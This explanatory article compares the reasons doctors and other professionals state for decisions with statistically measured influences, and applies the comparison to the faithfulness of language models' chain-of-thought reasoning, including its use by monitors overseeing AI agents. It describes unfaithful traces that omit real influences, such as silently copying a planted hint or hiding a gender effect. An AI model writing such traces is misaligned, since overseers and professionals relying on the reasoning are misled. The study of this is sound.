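# Experts' stated and actual reasons, and what they imply for chain-of-thought faithfulness

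## What does it mean for a stated reason to be the real one?

A stated reason is what a decision-maker says led to a decision. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared the reasons that doctors, stockbrokers and other professionals give with statistical estimates of what influenced their decisions. The two often differ, and researchers still dispute how much of the gap comes from poor self-knowledge and how much from poor measurement. The same comparison now matters for language models, because many of them write out a line of reasoning before they answer, and people read it to find out why the model gave that answer.

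Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, asked general practitioners (GPs) around Plymouth, England, to decide whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. The doctors were given 13 facts about each patient, including cholesterol level, age, smoking and diabetes. Afterwards, an interviewer asked each doctor to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each fact had influenced their decisions. Suppose a doctor answers that cholesterol and family history mattered most and that smoking made no difference. Suppose also that a language model is given the description of one such patient, writes a few paragraphs about the cholesterol reading and the family history of heart disease, and recommends the drug.

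Both accounts sound like medical reasoning, but neither shows on its own what influenced the decision. Something the doctor never noticed may have swayed the ratings, and the model's paragraphs may have had little to do with the recommendation at the end of them. To find out, someone has to measure the influence of each fact without relying on the account. For the doctor, that means seeing how the ratings change across many patients as the facts vary. For the model, it can mean changing one fact in the description, leaving the rest alone and running the model again. The measurement must also be able to contradict the account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition for checks on explanations of AI systems, because almost any explanation will pass a check that can never refute one.

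### Cues, policies and weights

Most of the vocabulary comes from judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, which uses statistics to estimate how someone decides from many of their decisions. A *cue* is one piece of information available to the decision-maker, such as a patient's age. A *policy* is the stable way a decision-maker turns cues into decisions over many cases. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on GPs' prescribing, defines a policy as a static description of how judgments relate to cues over a set of cases, so identifying a policy requires a series of decisions.

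A cue's *measured weight* is its influence as estimated from the decisions themselves. The estimate usually comes from regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best reproduce the decisions from the cues. A cue's *stated weight* is the influence the decision-maker says it had. *Self-insight* is the degree to which stated weights match measured ones. A doctor can know a lot of medicine and still have poor self-insight. For example, she may know that diabetes raises the risk of heart disease but misjudge how much a patient's diabetes affected her own prescriptions.

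Calling measured weights the "real" reasons requires some care, because they describe how decisions vary with the cues but not the steps in between. As Harries recounts, the psychologist Hoffman called a model built from such weights "paramorphic" in 1960, meaning that it matches the pattern of the judgments but may not match the process behind them. A doctor who works through a mental checklist and a doctor who recognizes a familiar type of patient at a glance could end up with the same weights.

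Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly argues that researchers who use language models to explain human choices should first name the target of the explanation. The information a person used and the rule they applied to it are different targets, and evidence about the first doesn't automatically establish the second. When researchers compare stated with measured weights, their target is the use of information, meaning which cues moved the decision, in which direction and how far. Although this target is modest, a report about it can be plainly wrong.

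Harries points out that a correct account doesn't prove that the doctor looked inward, because the doctor may have worked out the answer as an outsider would, by thinking about what usually matters in such cases. An incorrect account doesn't prove that the doctor didn't know the real reasons, since the doctor may have misreported them on purpose or understood the question differently from the researcher. How an account came to be right matters little to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on it.

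### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem (25 + 144 = 169, whose square root is 13), adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

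Users can get such text from an ordinary language model by telling it to think step by step. A *reasoning model* does this without being told, because its developers trained it to reason at length before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats this difference as important. An ordinary model's prompted reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes, whereas a reasoning model's trace can serve as working memory for the computation. Reasoning models had become mainstream by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

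A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before, so the words of a trace can affect the answer that follows. An explanation that a user requests after seeing the answer played no part in producing it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe an extreme case of such an explanation, in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, attaches a text to each decision the system makes. The text may read well, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the system made the decision.

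A trace that comes before the answer can influence it, but doesn't necessarily do so. The model in the triangle example might have arrived at 30 with half of its steps deleted. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed that when makers present a system as transparent by design, we should treat that transparency as a claim and test it like any other. They were writing before chains of thought came into use, but the rule fits these traces well. The Plymouth doctors gave their ratings after the last patient, so the ratings were explanations after the fact. A doctor thinking aloud over each patient would be closer to a trace, at least in timing.

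### Faithful and plausible

The terms for judging such accounts also come from Jacovi and Goldberg. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. An explanation can have one without the other, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation may convince people even when the model's answer is wrong. The distinction began with language-processing systems in general, and Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied it to the explanations language models give of their own answers, including chains of thought.

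Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness can't be tested by showing a piece of reasoning to an expert and asking whether it looks right. The expert can't see the process that the text is supposed to describe, and if the expert already understood the model, nobody would need the explanation. So the expert's verdict measures plausibility. Scoring the text against the reasons a person would have given has the same problem, since it rewards the system for sounding as people think it should, even when a faithful account of a bad decision ought to look bad.

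An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. They imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the words in a text that drove a system's answer. By design, it instead highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the sensible-looking highlights more convincing, so they rely on those answers and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

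They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful and are shown to someone who will act on them. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the system's actual reasoning.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined search will almost always find a counterexample. A user therefore learns very little from a flat verdict of "unfaithful" based on one. Users need to know whether the explanation is faithful enough for their purpose, and it may be for one kind of task but not for another.

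Barez and colleagues are much more skeptical about chains of thought and set stricter conditions. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so if someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was not a reason for it. The account must also be complete, meaning it discloses all the relevant causes, though they accept that it need not match the internal computation piece by piece. Finally, the reasoning must be sound. This last condition fits poorly with the other two, because a model that reaches its answer by a bad inference and writes that inference down has described its reasoning accurately. Calling it unfaithful would confuse the quality of the reasoning with the accuracy of the account. Comparisons of stated and measured weights do not assess soundness.

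### Omission and overclaiming

A report about cues can go wrong in two ways. *Omission* is leaving out a cue that influenced the decision. The imaginary doctor said that smoking made no difference, which is an omission if the ratings show that the doctor prescribes less readily to smokers than to otherwise identical patients. *Overclaiming* is reporting a cue that had little or no influence, or overstating a cue's influence. The doctor also ranked family history near the top, which is overclaiming if otherwise identical patients get the same ratings with and without a family history of heart disease.

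Both errors have counterparts in a reasoning trace. Barez and colleagues add a false hint to their triangle problem, that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model might copy 32 into its last step without indicating where the number came from, which would be an omission. A trace would overclaim if it dwelt on a patient's age but the recommendation stayed the same whatever age the user entered.

Calling an omission an error assumes that leaving a factor out of an explanation implies it had no influence. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) make that assumption explicit in *Walk the Talk?*. They consider a model that compares two applicants for a nursing job and justifies its choice by their skills and personal traits. They argue that the explanation implies gender played no part because it doesn't mention gender. Their definition of faithfulness compares the influences an explanation implies with those that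 actually affect the answer, so it catches both real influences that the explanation omits and false ones that it cites.

The assumption is safer when people are asked about every cue. The Plymouth interviewer asked about all 13, so a doctor who thought smoking irrelevant had to say so. A model writing freely has no such list, and a cue may be missing just because the trace was short. Researchers have to decide how much to infer from a missing cue, and their decision can change how many omissions they count.

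The two errors are also worth distinguishing because they do different harm. An omission hides a cause, possibly the one someone most needed to know. Overclaiming gives false comfort, as when a patient wrongly believes that a doctor has considered their diabetes. A single score for self-insight or faithfulness combines the two errors. Matton and colleagues argue that knowing which influences an explanation misrepresents is at least as important as knowing the score, because a developer who learns that explanations hide the effect of gender knows what to fix.

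### One decision or the whole policy

A report can be true of how someone decides in general but false of a particular decision, or the reverse. In an invented example, a doctor's typical patient has a cholesterol level of 7.2 mmol/l and no diabetes, and the doctor rates the chance of prescribing for that patient at 40%. Each 0.1 mmol/l above that level adds 4 percentage points, each 0.1 below subtracts 4, and diabetes adds 15. The Plymouth patients ranged from 6.5 to 8.0 mmol/l, so over that range cholesterol can shift the rating by 60 points and diabetes by only 15. "I go mainly by cholesterol" is therefore a true statement of this doctor's policy.

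A patient with diabetes and a cholesterol level of exactly 7.2 mmol/l then gets a rating of 55%. Diabetes accounts for the whole difference between this rating and the typical patient's. "Mainly cholesterol" is therefore a false explanation of why this patient scored higher than usual, while "it was the diabetes" is true of this patient but false of the policy. The explanation changes if the comparison is with a patient at 6.5 mmol/l without diabetes, because cholesterol then adds 28 points and diabetes 15. Any claim about why one decision came out as it did depends on a comparison, which people seldom specify.

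Real doctors are also less regular than this one. They may rate the same patient differently the second time, and Harries calls the agreement between the two sets of ratings *consistency*. A policy therefore leaves part of each decision unexplained. If a doctor reports that a passing consideration affected one rating, weights estimated over 130 patients can't confirm or refute that report.

Single cases are easier to examine in language models than in people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, with and without a change to one cue, and the model need not remember the earlier runs. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness both for a single question and for a set of questions. The score for a set is the average of the scores for its questions, so it still summarizes explanations of single answers and doesn't test a general statement such as "I go mainly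 by cholesterol." The doctors' ratings were general statements, so they should be compared with weights estimated over all the patients. A trace is about one question, so the fair test is how changing a cue affects the answer to that question.

### Who relies on reasoning traces

How strict the test should be depends on what people use the trace for, and much of the current interest is in oversight. Developers increasingly deploy models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they can't yet guarantee that these agents will behave as intended. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, it is now typical to have one AI system monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. OpenAI has also relied on chains of thought for oversight so far, but its researchers expect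 models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

A monitor of this kind can work with an incomplete account. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that a trace adds a valuable layer of safety even if it doesn't represent the whole reasoning process. That seems right for catching misbehavior, since a trace that credits a few cues with too much influence does little damage as long as it includes the one that matters. A doctor or lawyer who reads a trace to decide whether to accept a recommendation needs more from it. Barez and colleagues describe medical and legal systems whose designers offer the trace as the explanation of the output. In these settings, a reason that sounds right but had no influence on the output can be enough to persuade a professional.

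## How can a professional's actual reasons be measured?

In judgment analysis, researchers estimate each cue's influence from one person's judgments of many cases. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, divide these judgments into a systematic part, which varies with the cues, and a leftover part, which doesn't. The systematic part is the person's policy.

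### From a set of cases to a policy

Researchers begin by choosing the cues, and no later analysis can give a weight to a cue that nobody recorded. Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues (2008), in *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement to study caregivers' medical decision*, reviewed 30 studies in which doctors, nurses or medical students judged written cases. Most of the research teams took their cues from the medical literature, expert opinion or guidelines, and a few used patient files. Half of the studies used six cues or fewer. They recommend at most six to eight, because people struggle to combine more, so the Plymouth GPs, with 13 cues and 130 patients, had an unusually demanding task. However, a case with only four facts may not seem like a real patient.

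Most medical studies use "paper patients", written descriptions with a fixed opening and a set of facts that vary from one case to the next. They let researchers show identical patients to many doctors, which is nearly impossible with real ones, and they separate judging from observing, since every doctor starts from the same findings. Researchers can test whether doctors judge paper patients as they judge real ones. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, describe rheumatologists who rated the severity of disease in their own clinic patients and then, some weeks later, rated the same findings on paper. In a typical result, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.9, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A similar comparison for ear infections found weaker agreement. Harries adds that the paper cases need to resemble the mix of patients the doctor sees,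 and that some studies that found poor agreement had not done this.

Experts usually give each judgment on a scale, such as the chance from 0 to 100 of prescribing a drug, because a graded answer carries more information than a yes or no. Researchers repeat some cases to measure consistency. Harries reports that the correlation between first and second judgments typically averages about 0.7 but varies widely between people, from 0.19 to 0.93 in one study. If only a few cases repeat, experts may remember their earlier answers and look more consistent than they are. Policies can also be fairly stable over time. Kirwan and colleagues found that seven physicians who judged the same paper patients a year apart agreed with their earlier judgments at 0.70, not much below the 0.76 for duplicates within a single session. But one trainee GP's policy moved toward her trainer's over six months.

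Researchers then fit the regression equation:

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

*Y* is the judgment on one case. *X₁* to *Xₖ* are the values of the *k* cues in that case, with a yes/no cue entered as 1 or 0. *b₁* to *bₖ* are the weights on the cues. Each weight is how much the judgment changes when its cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. *b₀* is a constant that sets the starting level, and *e* is the error, the part of this judgment that the weighted sum doesn't reproduce. The fitting procedure picks the constant and weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors over all the cases.

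The invented doctor whose rating rose by 4 points for each 0.1 mmol/l of cholesterol, and by 15 points for diabetes, has this equation:

rating = −248 + 40 × cholesterol + 15 × diabetes

A patient at 7.5 mmol/l with diabetes gets −248 + 300 + 15, or 67. The weights 40 and 15 aren't directly comparable, because one is per mmol/l and the other is for having diabetes. Researchers therefore often convert them to standardized weights, which express each cue's effect in terms of how much that cue varied across the cases. Standardized weights can be compared, but they depend on which cases were used. If the patients had ranged from 5 to 9 mmol/l instead of 6.5 to 8, cholesterol would have had a larger standardized weight in the same doctor's policy.

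Each judge needs a separate equation, because experts often differ and an average can hide their differences. Kirwan and colleagues describe two rheumatologists who shared a department and a group of patients. One heavily weighted the patient's overall assessment of the disease, and the other ignored it. Averages also make people look more consistent than they are. Doherty and colleagues describe a study by Roose and Doherty in which 16 insurance managers judged case files for hiring. The linear model of their averaged judgments fitted better than the model of any one manager.

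Finally, researchers test the equation on held-out cases, because a regression can fit chance patterns as well as a real policy. With 13 cues and only 14 cases, it can generally reproduce any ratings, even random ones. Roose and Doherty had 66 cues per file, so they used 200 files to estimate the policies and kept another 160 for the test. On the held-out files, the correlation between each manager's judgments and the model's predictions ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Other professionals have been easier to predict. Kirwan and colleagues report that models of rheumatologists explained 88 percent of the variance in the doctors' judgments of new patients.

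A model may fit a judge's ratings poorly because the model is wrong or because the judge is inconsistent, and having the judge rate the same cases twice helps tell these apart. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) had two people rate the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then do it again several days later. For the first judge, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.95, and the two rounds of ratings correlated with each other at 0.88. For the second judge, the figures were 0.83 and 0.84. No model can fully predict inconsistent ratings, so Hoffman divided each model's correlation by the square root of the correlation between the judge's two rounds, which estimates how well the model would fit a perfectly consistent judge. The first judge's figure rose to 1, so a weighted sum captured practically everything repeatable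 in those ratings. The second judge's rose only to 0.91, which left about 18 percent of the variance unexplained even after allowing for inconsistency, presumably because this judge used the information in some way that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor rates eight patients, one for each combination of three yes/no cues, A, B and C. The doctor gives a rating of 75 to patients with both A and B, 65 to those with A but not B, 35 to those with B but not A, and 25 to those with neither. C makes no difference, so each rating occurs twice, once with C and once without.

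The effect of A is the average of the four ratings with A (75, 75, 65 and 65, or 70 on average) minus the average of the four without it (35, 35, 25 and 25, or 30 on average), which is 40 points. The same calculation gives 10 points for B and 0 for C. As shares of their 50-point total, the effects are 80% for A, 20% for B and 0% for C. Suppose the doctor, asked to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, gives 50 to A, 30 to B and 20 to C.

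| Cue | Average rating with it | Average rating without it | Effect | Share of the effects | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| B | 55 | 45 | 10 | 20% | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 20 |

The doctor ranks the cues correctly but spreads the points too evenly. A gets 30 points too few, B gets 10 too many, and C gets 20 even though it had no effect. By the definitions used so far, the 20 points for C are the plainest case of overclaiming, and B's extra 10 are a milder one. The doctor omitted neither of the cues that mattered, since both received points.

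Regression gives the same answer for these ratings, 25 + 40A + 10B + 0C. Real data are messier. If a doctor's ratings were inconsistent, C's effect might come out at 3 or −2, and whether that counted as an influence would depend on the number of cases. The shares also depend on which index of importance is used.

### Independent cues and realistic cues

The eight patients form a *factorial design*, which includes every combination of the cue values. Half the patients with A also have B, and so do half the patients without A, so B can't distort the estimate of A's effect. The same holds for every other pair of cues. Because the researcher set the cues independently, a difference between the average ratings with and without a cue is evidence that the cue itself changed the rating. The design also helps detect whether one cue changes the effect of another, because it includes every combination.

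The number of possible cases grows quickly as cues are added. Thirteen yes/no cues have 8,192 combinations, more than any doctor will rate, so researchers usually present only a selection. Doherty and colleagues describe a reenactment of the negotiations over a 1971 strike at Dow Chemical, where four issues with five possible settlements each made 625 possible contracts. The negotiators judged a random sample of 25. Varying cues independently can also produce unrealistic patients, such as someone severely overweight with the training habits of an athlete. A doctor may treat such a case as a puzzle, or disbelieve part of it without saying so.

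In a *representative design*, the cues occur together as they do in life. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* (2000) used this design, with authentic written case descriptions. Every patient described had cholesterol of at least 5.5 mmol/l, and seven other cues varied. The study had responses from 38 doctors in the Stockholm area. Such a design shows how doctors judge roughly the mix of patients they really see, but it is much worse at showing which of two related cues they used.

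Suppose that in the worked example A and C always occur together, so the doctor sees only patients with both or neither. The ratings are still 75, 65, 35 and 25, but the average with C is now 70 and the average without it is 30. C therefore appears to have an effect of 40 points, the same as A. If the doctor says "I went by C", these ratings cannot show that the claim is false, although the full set of eight patients does.

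Regression can usually separate real cues to some extent because they are rarely perfectly correlated, but the result can still mislead. Harries describes an experiment by Phelps and Shanteau in which the same judges saw some cases with correlated cues and others with independent cues. The usual regression suggested that each judge used at most three cues when the cues were correlated, but they used nine to eleven when the cues were independent. Someone who saw only the first result might have accused the judges of claiming to use far more information than they did.

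The choice of design therefore depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether smoking affects a doctor's rating at all, the researcher should vary smoking independently of everything else. Measuring how much smoking matters across the doctor's actual practice requires cases whose features vary and correlate as they do there. Many laboratory studies left out these correlations. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a review of judgment research, classed 62 percent of the laboratory tasks as having no correlation among the cues, while every field study had some.

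### The lens model

Karelaia and Hogarth's review uses a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for visual perception. Kenneth Hammond extended it to clinical judgment in 1955. In Brunswik's *lens model*, the cues sit like a lens between the true state of the world and a person's judgment of it. On one side is, for example, whether a patient really has pneumonia, and on the other is the doctor's estimate of the chance. The cues, such as fever and cough, are imperfect signs of the truth, and the doctor relies on them to varying degrees. Researchers fit one regression to predict the truth from the cues and another to predict the judgments from the same cues. The *lens model equation* connects the two:

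rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Here *rₐ*, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. *Rₑ* is the correlation between the truth and its best linear prediction from the cues, so it measures how predictable the environment is. *Rₛ* is the correlation between the judgments and their best linear prediction from the cues. *G* is the correlation between these two sets of predictions, and it is high when the judge's weights produce nearly the same predictions as the best weights. *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two linear models. It rises above zero when the judge uses valid information that neither model captures, perhaps an unrecorded cue or a pattern among the cues.

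Because the first three quantities multiply, a doctor with excellent weights can still judge badly if she applies them erratically. Studying stated reasons, though, requires only the judge's side of the lens. A doctor can be right about which cues drive her estimates even if they are the wrong cues to use, and researchers can measure her policy without knowing what happened to the patients.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), analyzed 249 environments.) The average *Rₛ* was 0.80. Squaring this correlation gives the share of variance explained, so a typical linear model accounted for roughly 64 percent of the variance in a person's judgments. That is a good fit for such a simple equation, but it leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.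 Karelaia and Hogarth call *Rₛ* consistency, but Harries notes that a low value can mean either that the judge is inconsistent or that the judge consistently follows a policy that isn't a weighted sum.

The other averages suggest that much of the leftover variance was noise. Achievement averaged 0.55, but the correlation with the truth would have averaged 0.64 if linear models had replaced the judges and applied the same weights consistently. The judges' inconsistency therefore lowered their accuracy more than anything their linear models missed raised it, and *C* averaged only 0.05.

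In tasks with expert judges, however, *C* averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Linear models fitted the experts' judgments about as well as the novices', but what they missed in the experts' judgments was more closely related to the truth. The experts may have used facts the researchers hadn't recorded or combined the cues in ways a weighted sum can't express. So when an expert gives a reason that isn't in the fitted equation, the equation alone can't show that the expert is wrong.

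### What a good fit leaves open

Hoffman called such models paramorphic because they can match the judgments without matching the process. His illustration uses two cues, X and Y, with positive values. One judge might add them, while another might square each cue, add the squares to twice the product of the cues, and take the square root of the total. With X = 3 and Y = 4, the first gets 7, and the second gets the square root of 9 + 16 + 24, which is also 7. The two procedures always agree, so no number of judgments could show which one a person used.

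He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, so it takes other tests to tell them apart. Similarly, a regression equation can fit a professional's judgments without showing how the professional reached them, although Kirwan and colleagues allow that an equation may happen to match the thought process too.

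The warning matters in practice when one cue changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Imagine a second doctor who gives a rating of 75 when A and B are both present, 55 with A only, and 25 to everyone without A. B adds 20 points for patients with A and nothing for the rest. Yet the average effects are 40 for A and 10 for B, the same as the first doctor's, and a weighted sum fits the second doctor's ratings with a correlation of 0.97. This doctor could truthfully say "I only consider B if A is present," but a researcher who checked only the weights and the fit would have no reason to believe it.

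Researchers can add interactions to the equation, usually by including the product of two cues as an extra term. Hoffman tried something like this with a counseling psychologist, D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. In an interview, D described a complicated policy in which certain scores counted as pairs and made a difference only at the extremes. Hoffman turned this account into a model with two paired terms and extra emphasis on extreme scores. Its predictions correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, slightly below the 0.91 for a plain weighted sum of the eight scores. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he said it was perhaps reckless to generalize like this from one judge.

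That caution was warranted because Hoffman had to translate D's words into mathematics, and a different translation might have fitted better. His version also replaced the four paired scores with two products, so none of those scores could have an effect of its own. The comparison can't show whether D's description was partly wrong or the model represented it poorly.

Across many studies, Harries finds that adding terms to the equation usually improves the fit only a little. Some of that gain is spurious, because a more flexible equation also fits more of the noise. But a small gain in fit doesn't prove that the judge's policy is simple, as the second doctor shows. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed a widely used dataset in which clinicians judged mental disorder from patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Models that also accounted for the scatter of scores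 within each patient's profile fitted the judgments better than the linear model did, and the departures from linearity were systematic and made psychological sense.

Another alternative to the weighted sum is based on the limits of attention. In this model, people follow a *fast and frugal* heuristic, a short rule for checking cues one at a time and stopping as soon as one settles the matter. Such a rule is *noncompensatory*, which means that later cues can't outweigh the one that settled it, whereas in a weighted sum several weak cues together can outweigh a strong one.

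The first invented doctor shows how hard it can be to tell a weighted sum from a simpler rule. If this doctor prescribes whenever the rating is above 50, every patient with A gets the drug and nobody else does. A weighted sum with a cutoff reproduces all eight decisions, but so does the rule "prescribe if A is present", which doesn't include B. The ratings can reveal the difference because B changes them by 10 points, but a researcher who records only yes or no loses that evidence. Even with the ratings, a researcher can't tell whether the doctor considered the cues one after another or all at once, since a person could produce the same ratings by checking A, starting at 65 or 25, and then adding 10 for B.

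A regression model and a fast and frugal heuristic fitted the same physicians' judgments equally well, so their fit is no evidence for one over the other. The heuristic may still be the better psychological account because it requires less memory and attention from a busy doctor, and it is also easier to explain to the doctor afterwards. Under both models, the physicians used few cues and differed from one another, and the cues they said they used didn't match the ones in the models. The mismatch therefore didn't come from assuming that doctors add up weights. Testing a doctor's claim about sequence, such as "I check the cholesterol first and stop there if it's low", would need different evidence, for instance a record of which facts the doctor looked at and when.

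## How far do professionals' stated reasons differ from their measured ones?

Most studies find that professionals' stated reasons partly match those measured from their decisions. Professionals usually give a high rating to the cue that matters most, and the cues they dismiss rarely have much effect on their decisions. The most common error is to report using many more cues than researchers can detect in the decisions. The size of the gap depends on the task and the person.

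### The Plymouth prescribing study

The Plymouth GPs completed two other tasks besides the cholesterol one. Harries also asked how likely they were to prescribe tablets to prevent migraine, and hormone replacement therapy (HRT) for women around menopause. Each task had 130 imaginary patients and 13 cues. The analysis covers 33 doctors for cholesterol, 34 for migraine and 12 for HRT. The researchers contacted 202 doctors, of whom 35 volunteered and were paid. On average, these volunteers had qualified 15 years earlier.

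The cues varied almost independently, with no two correlated above 0.20. For each cue, the interviewer first asked which end of its range would make the doctor more likely to prescribe, then asked for a rating from 0 to 10, so each report had a direction as well as a size.

Harries counted a cue as used when its measured weight differed significantly from zero, meaning that chance was an unlikely explanation. By that standard, the doctors used about four of the 13 cues on average in each task, and individuals used between one and eight. Their reports were much longer. In the cholesterol task, the average doctor said that at least nine cues had mattered. These are the counts for 12 of the cues, out of 33 doctors:

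| Cue | Doctors who said it mattered | Doctors whose decisions it measurably affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 33 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 31 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 30 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 30 | 7 |
| Smoking | 29 | 14 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 27 | 6 |
| Age | 25 | 10 |
| Weight | 25 | 8 |
| Sex | 24 | 5 |
| Following advice on diet | 22 | 8 |
| Personality | 13 | 2 |
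| Occupation | 10 | 3 |

The remaining cue, the patient's attitude to treatment, measurably affected 16 doctors.

Nearly all the doctors correctly described how they used cholesterol. But high blood pressure had no measurable effect on the decisions of at least 23 of the 31 doctors who said it mattered, and family history had no measurable effect on the decisions of at least 23 of the 30 who cited it. In the interviews, 18 doctors said that smoking counted against prescribing and 11 said that it counted in favor. In their decisions, 11 were measurably less willing to prescribe for smokers and three were measurably more willing.

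Some doctors probably responded slightly to cues that are counted as unused in the table. Given how well the equations fitted on average, a cue needed a standardized weight of roughly 0.14 to count as used in the cholesterol task, and the average weight of cholesterol itself was only 0.38. Slight responses can't explain the whole gap, though, because the doctors also gave high ratings to cues with no detectable effect. On average, they rated 2.5 more cues above five than they measurably used in the cholesterol task, and 1.2 more in the migraine task. For HRT the difference was 0.9, which could be chance with only 12 doctors.

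Omission was much rarer. Cues with low ratings nearly always had small measured weights, while the weights of highly rated cues ranged from large to negligible. So these GPs were fairly reliable when they said that a fact had made no difference, and much less reliable when they said that it had mattered a lot.

In the migraine task, the doctors' ratings of how much each factor mattered were far more even than the factors' measured influence on their decisions. On average, they rated the frequency of attacks 9.2 and the duration of attacks 6.8, but the measured weights were 0.67 and 0.10. Duration's rating was therefore about three-quarters of frequency's, while its influence was about a seventh. Thirty of the 34 doctors said it mattered whether the patient missed work, but this measurably affected the decisions of nine. A rating from 0 to 10 isn't a share of a fixed total, so a doctor who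 gave duration a 7 may not have meant that it had three-quarters of frequency's influence. But that doesn't explain why so many doctors said missed work mattered at all.

Harries also rescaled the ratings to compare them directly with the measured weights, and found that the average stated weight was larger for nearly every cue. Part of that excess comes from the rescaling, which treats doctors as perfectly consistent, whereas measured weights shrink as decisions get noisier. In the cholesterol task, even a doctor whose ratings were exactly proportional to the measured weights would have had stated weights about 1.5 times as large. The clearest exception was the frequency of migraine attacks, by far the doctors' most influential cue, whose weight they understated despite this inflation.

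In two of the tasks, the doctors also described more similar policies than they followed. Harries predicted each doctor's decisions for all 130 patients, once from the stated weights and once from the measured weights, then measured how far the predictions for different doctors agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). For cholesterol, agreement was 0.62 with the stated weights and 0.46 with the measured weights. For HRT, it was 0.63 and 0.53. For migraine, the two were almost the same, at 0.75 and 0.76.

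Doctors with similar training could well describe similar policies while practicing different ones. Cholesterol-lowering drugs were still in dispute at the time, which left room for differences in practice. But estimation error also explains part of the gap, because it makes doctors' measured weights differ more than their actual policies do and doesn't affect their stated weights.

Harries scored each doctor's self-insight by correlating the 13 stated weights with the 13 measured ones. The average correlations were 0.66 for cholesterol, 0.69 for migraine and 0.67 for HRT. The similarity is surprising because the doctors were much less consistent about cholesterol than about migraine. When they judged 30 of the same patients again about ten months later, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.35 for cholesterol and 0.71 for migraine.

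### Reports that are too even

The Plymouth results fit an older pattern. As Harries recounts, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded in a 1971 review that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the importance of a few major ones. A bar chart of a person's measured weights would typically have one or two tall bars and many very short ones. A chart of their stated weights would be flatter, with hardly any bars at zero.

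The starkest figures come from a 1970 experiment in which Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher asked students to assess nations from four cues. Harries lists 131 students and 175 cases. Afterwards, 98 percent of the students reported using all four cues, but only 26 percent measurably did. At least 72 percent therefore claimed to use a cue that had no detectable influence on their judgments. Since there were only four cues, the difficulty of keeping track of a long list can't explain much of this gap.

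People with relevant training, not just students, report using cues that have little effect on their judgments. In 1987 Mear and Firth had 38 people judge the risk and return of investments in 30 cases, using nine cues. According to Harries, their stated weights were almost never zero, although they were closer to the measured weights than equal weights would have been. In a 1984 study by Holzman and colleagues, doctors who answered a questionnaire about their HRT decisions also reported using cues that were statistically unimportant.

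In a 1986 study by Kirwan and colleagues, 89 doctors assessed rheumatoid arthritis in 50 cases, each described by ten cues. Harries reports that for 49 of the doctors, weighting all the cues equally reproduced their judgments better than their own stated weights did.

Overclaiming in these studies means claiming to use a cue that had no detectable effect in a particular equation, usually a weighted sum. Such an equation can miss a cue that matters only in combination with another. Slovic's *Analyzing the Expert Judge* found such combinations with two stockbrokers who rated stocks on 11 factors. People may also be reporting what they looked at. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) supports this, because GPs' ratings were closer to the information 30 of them chose to see than to the information that affected their decisions.

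### Where reports came closer

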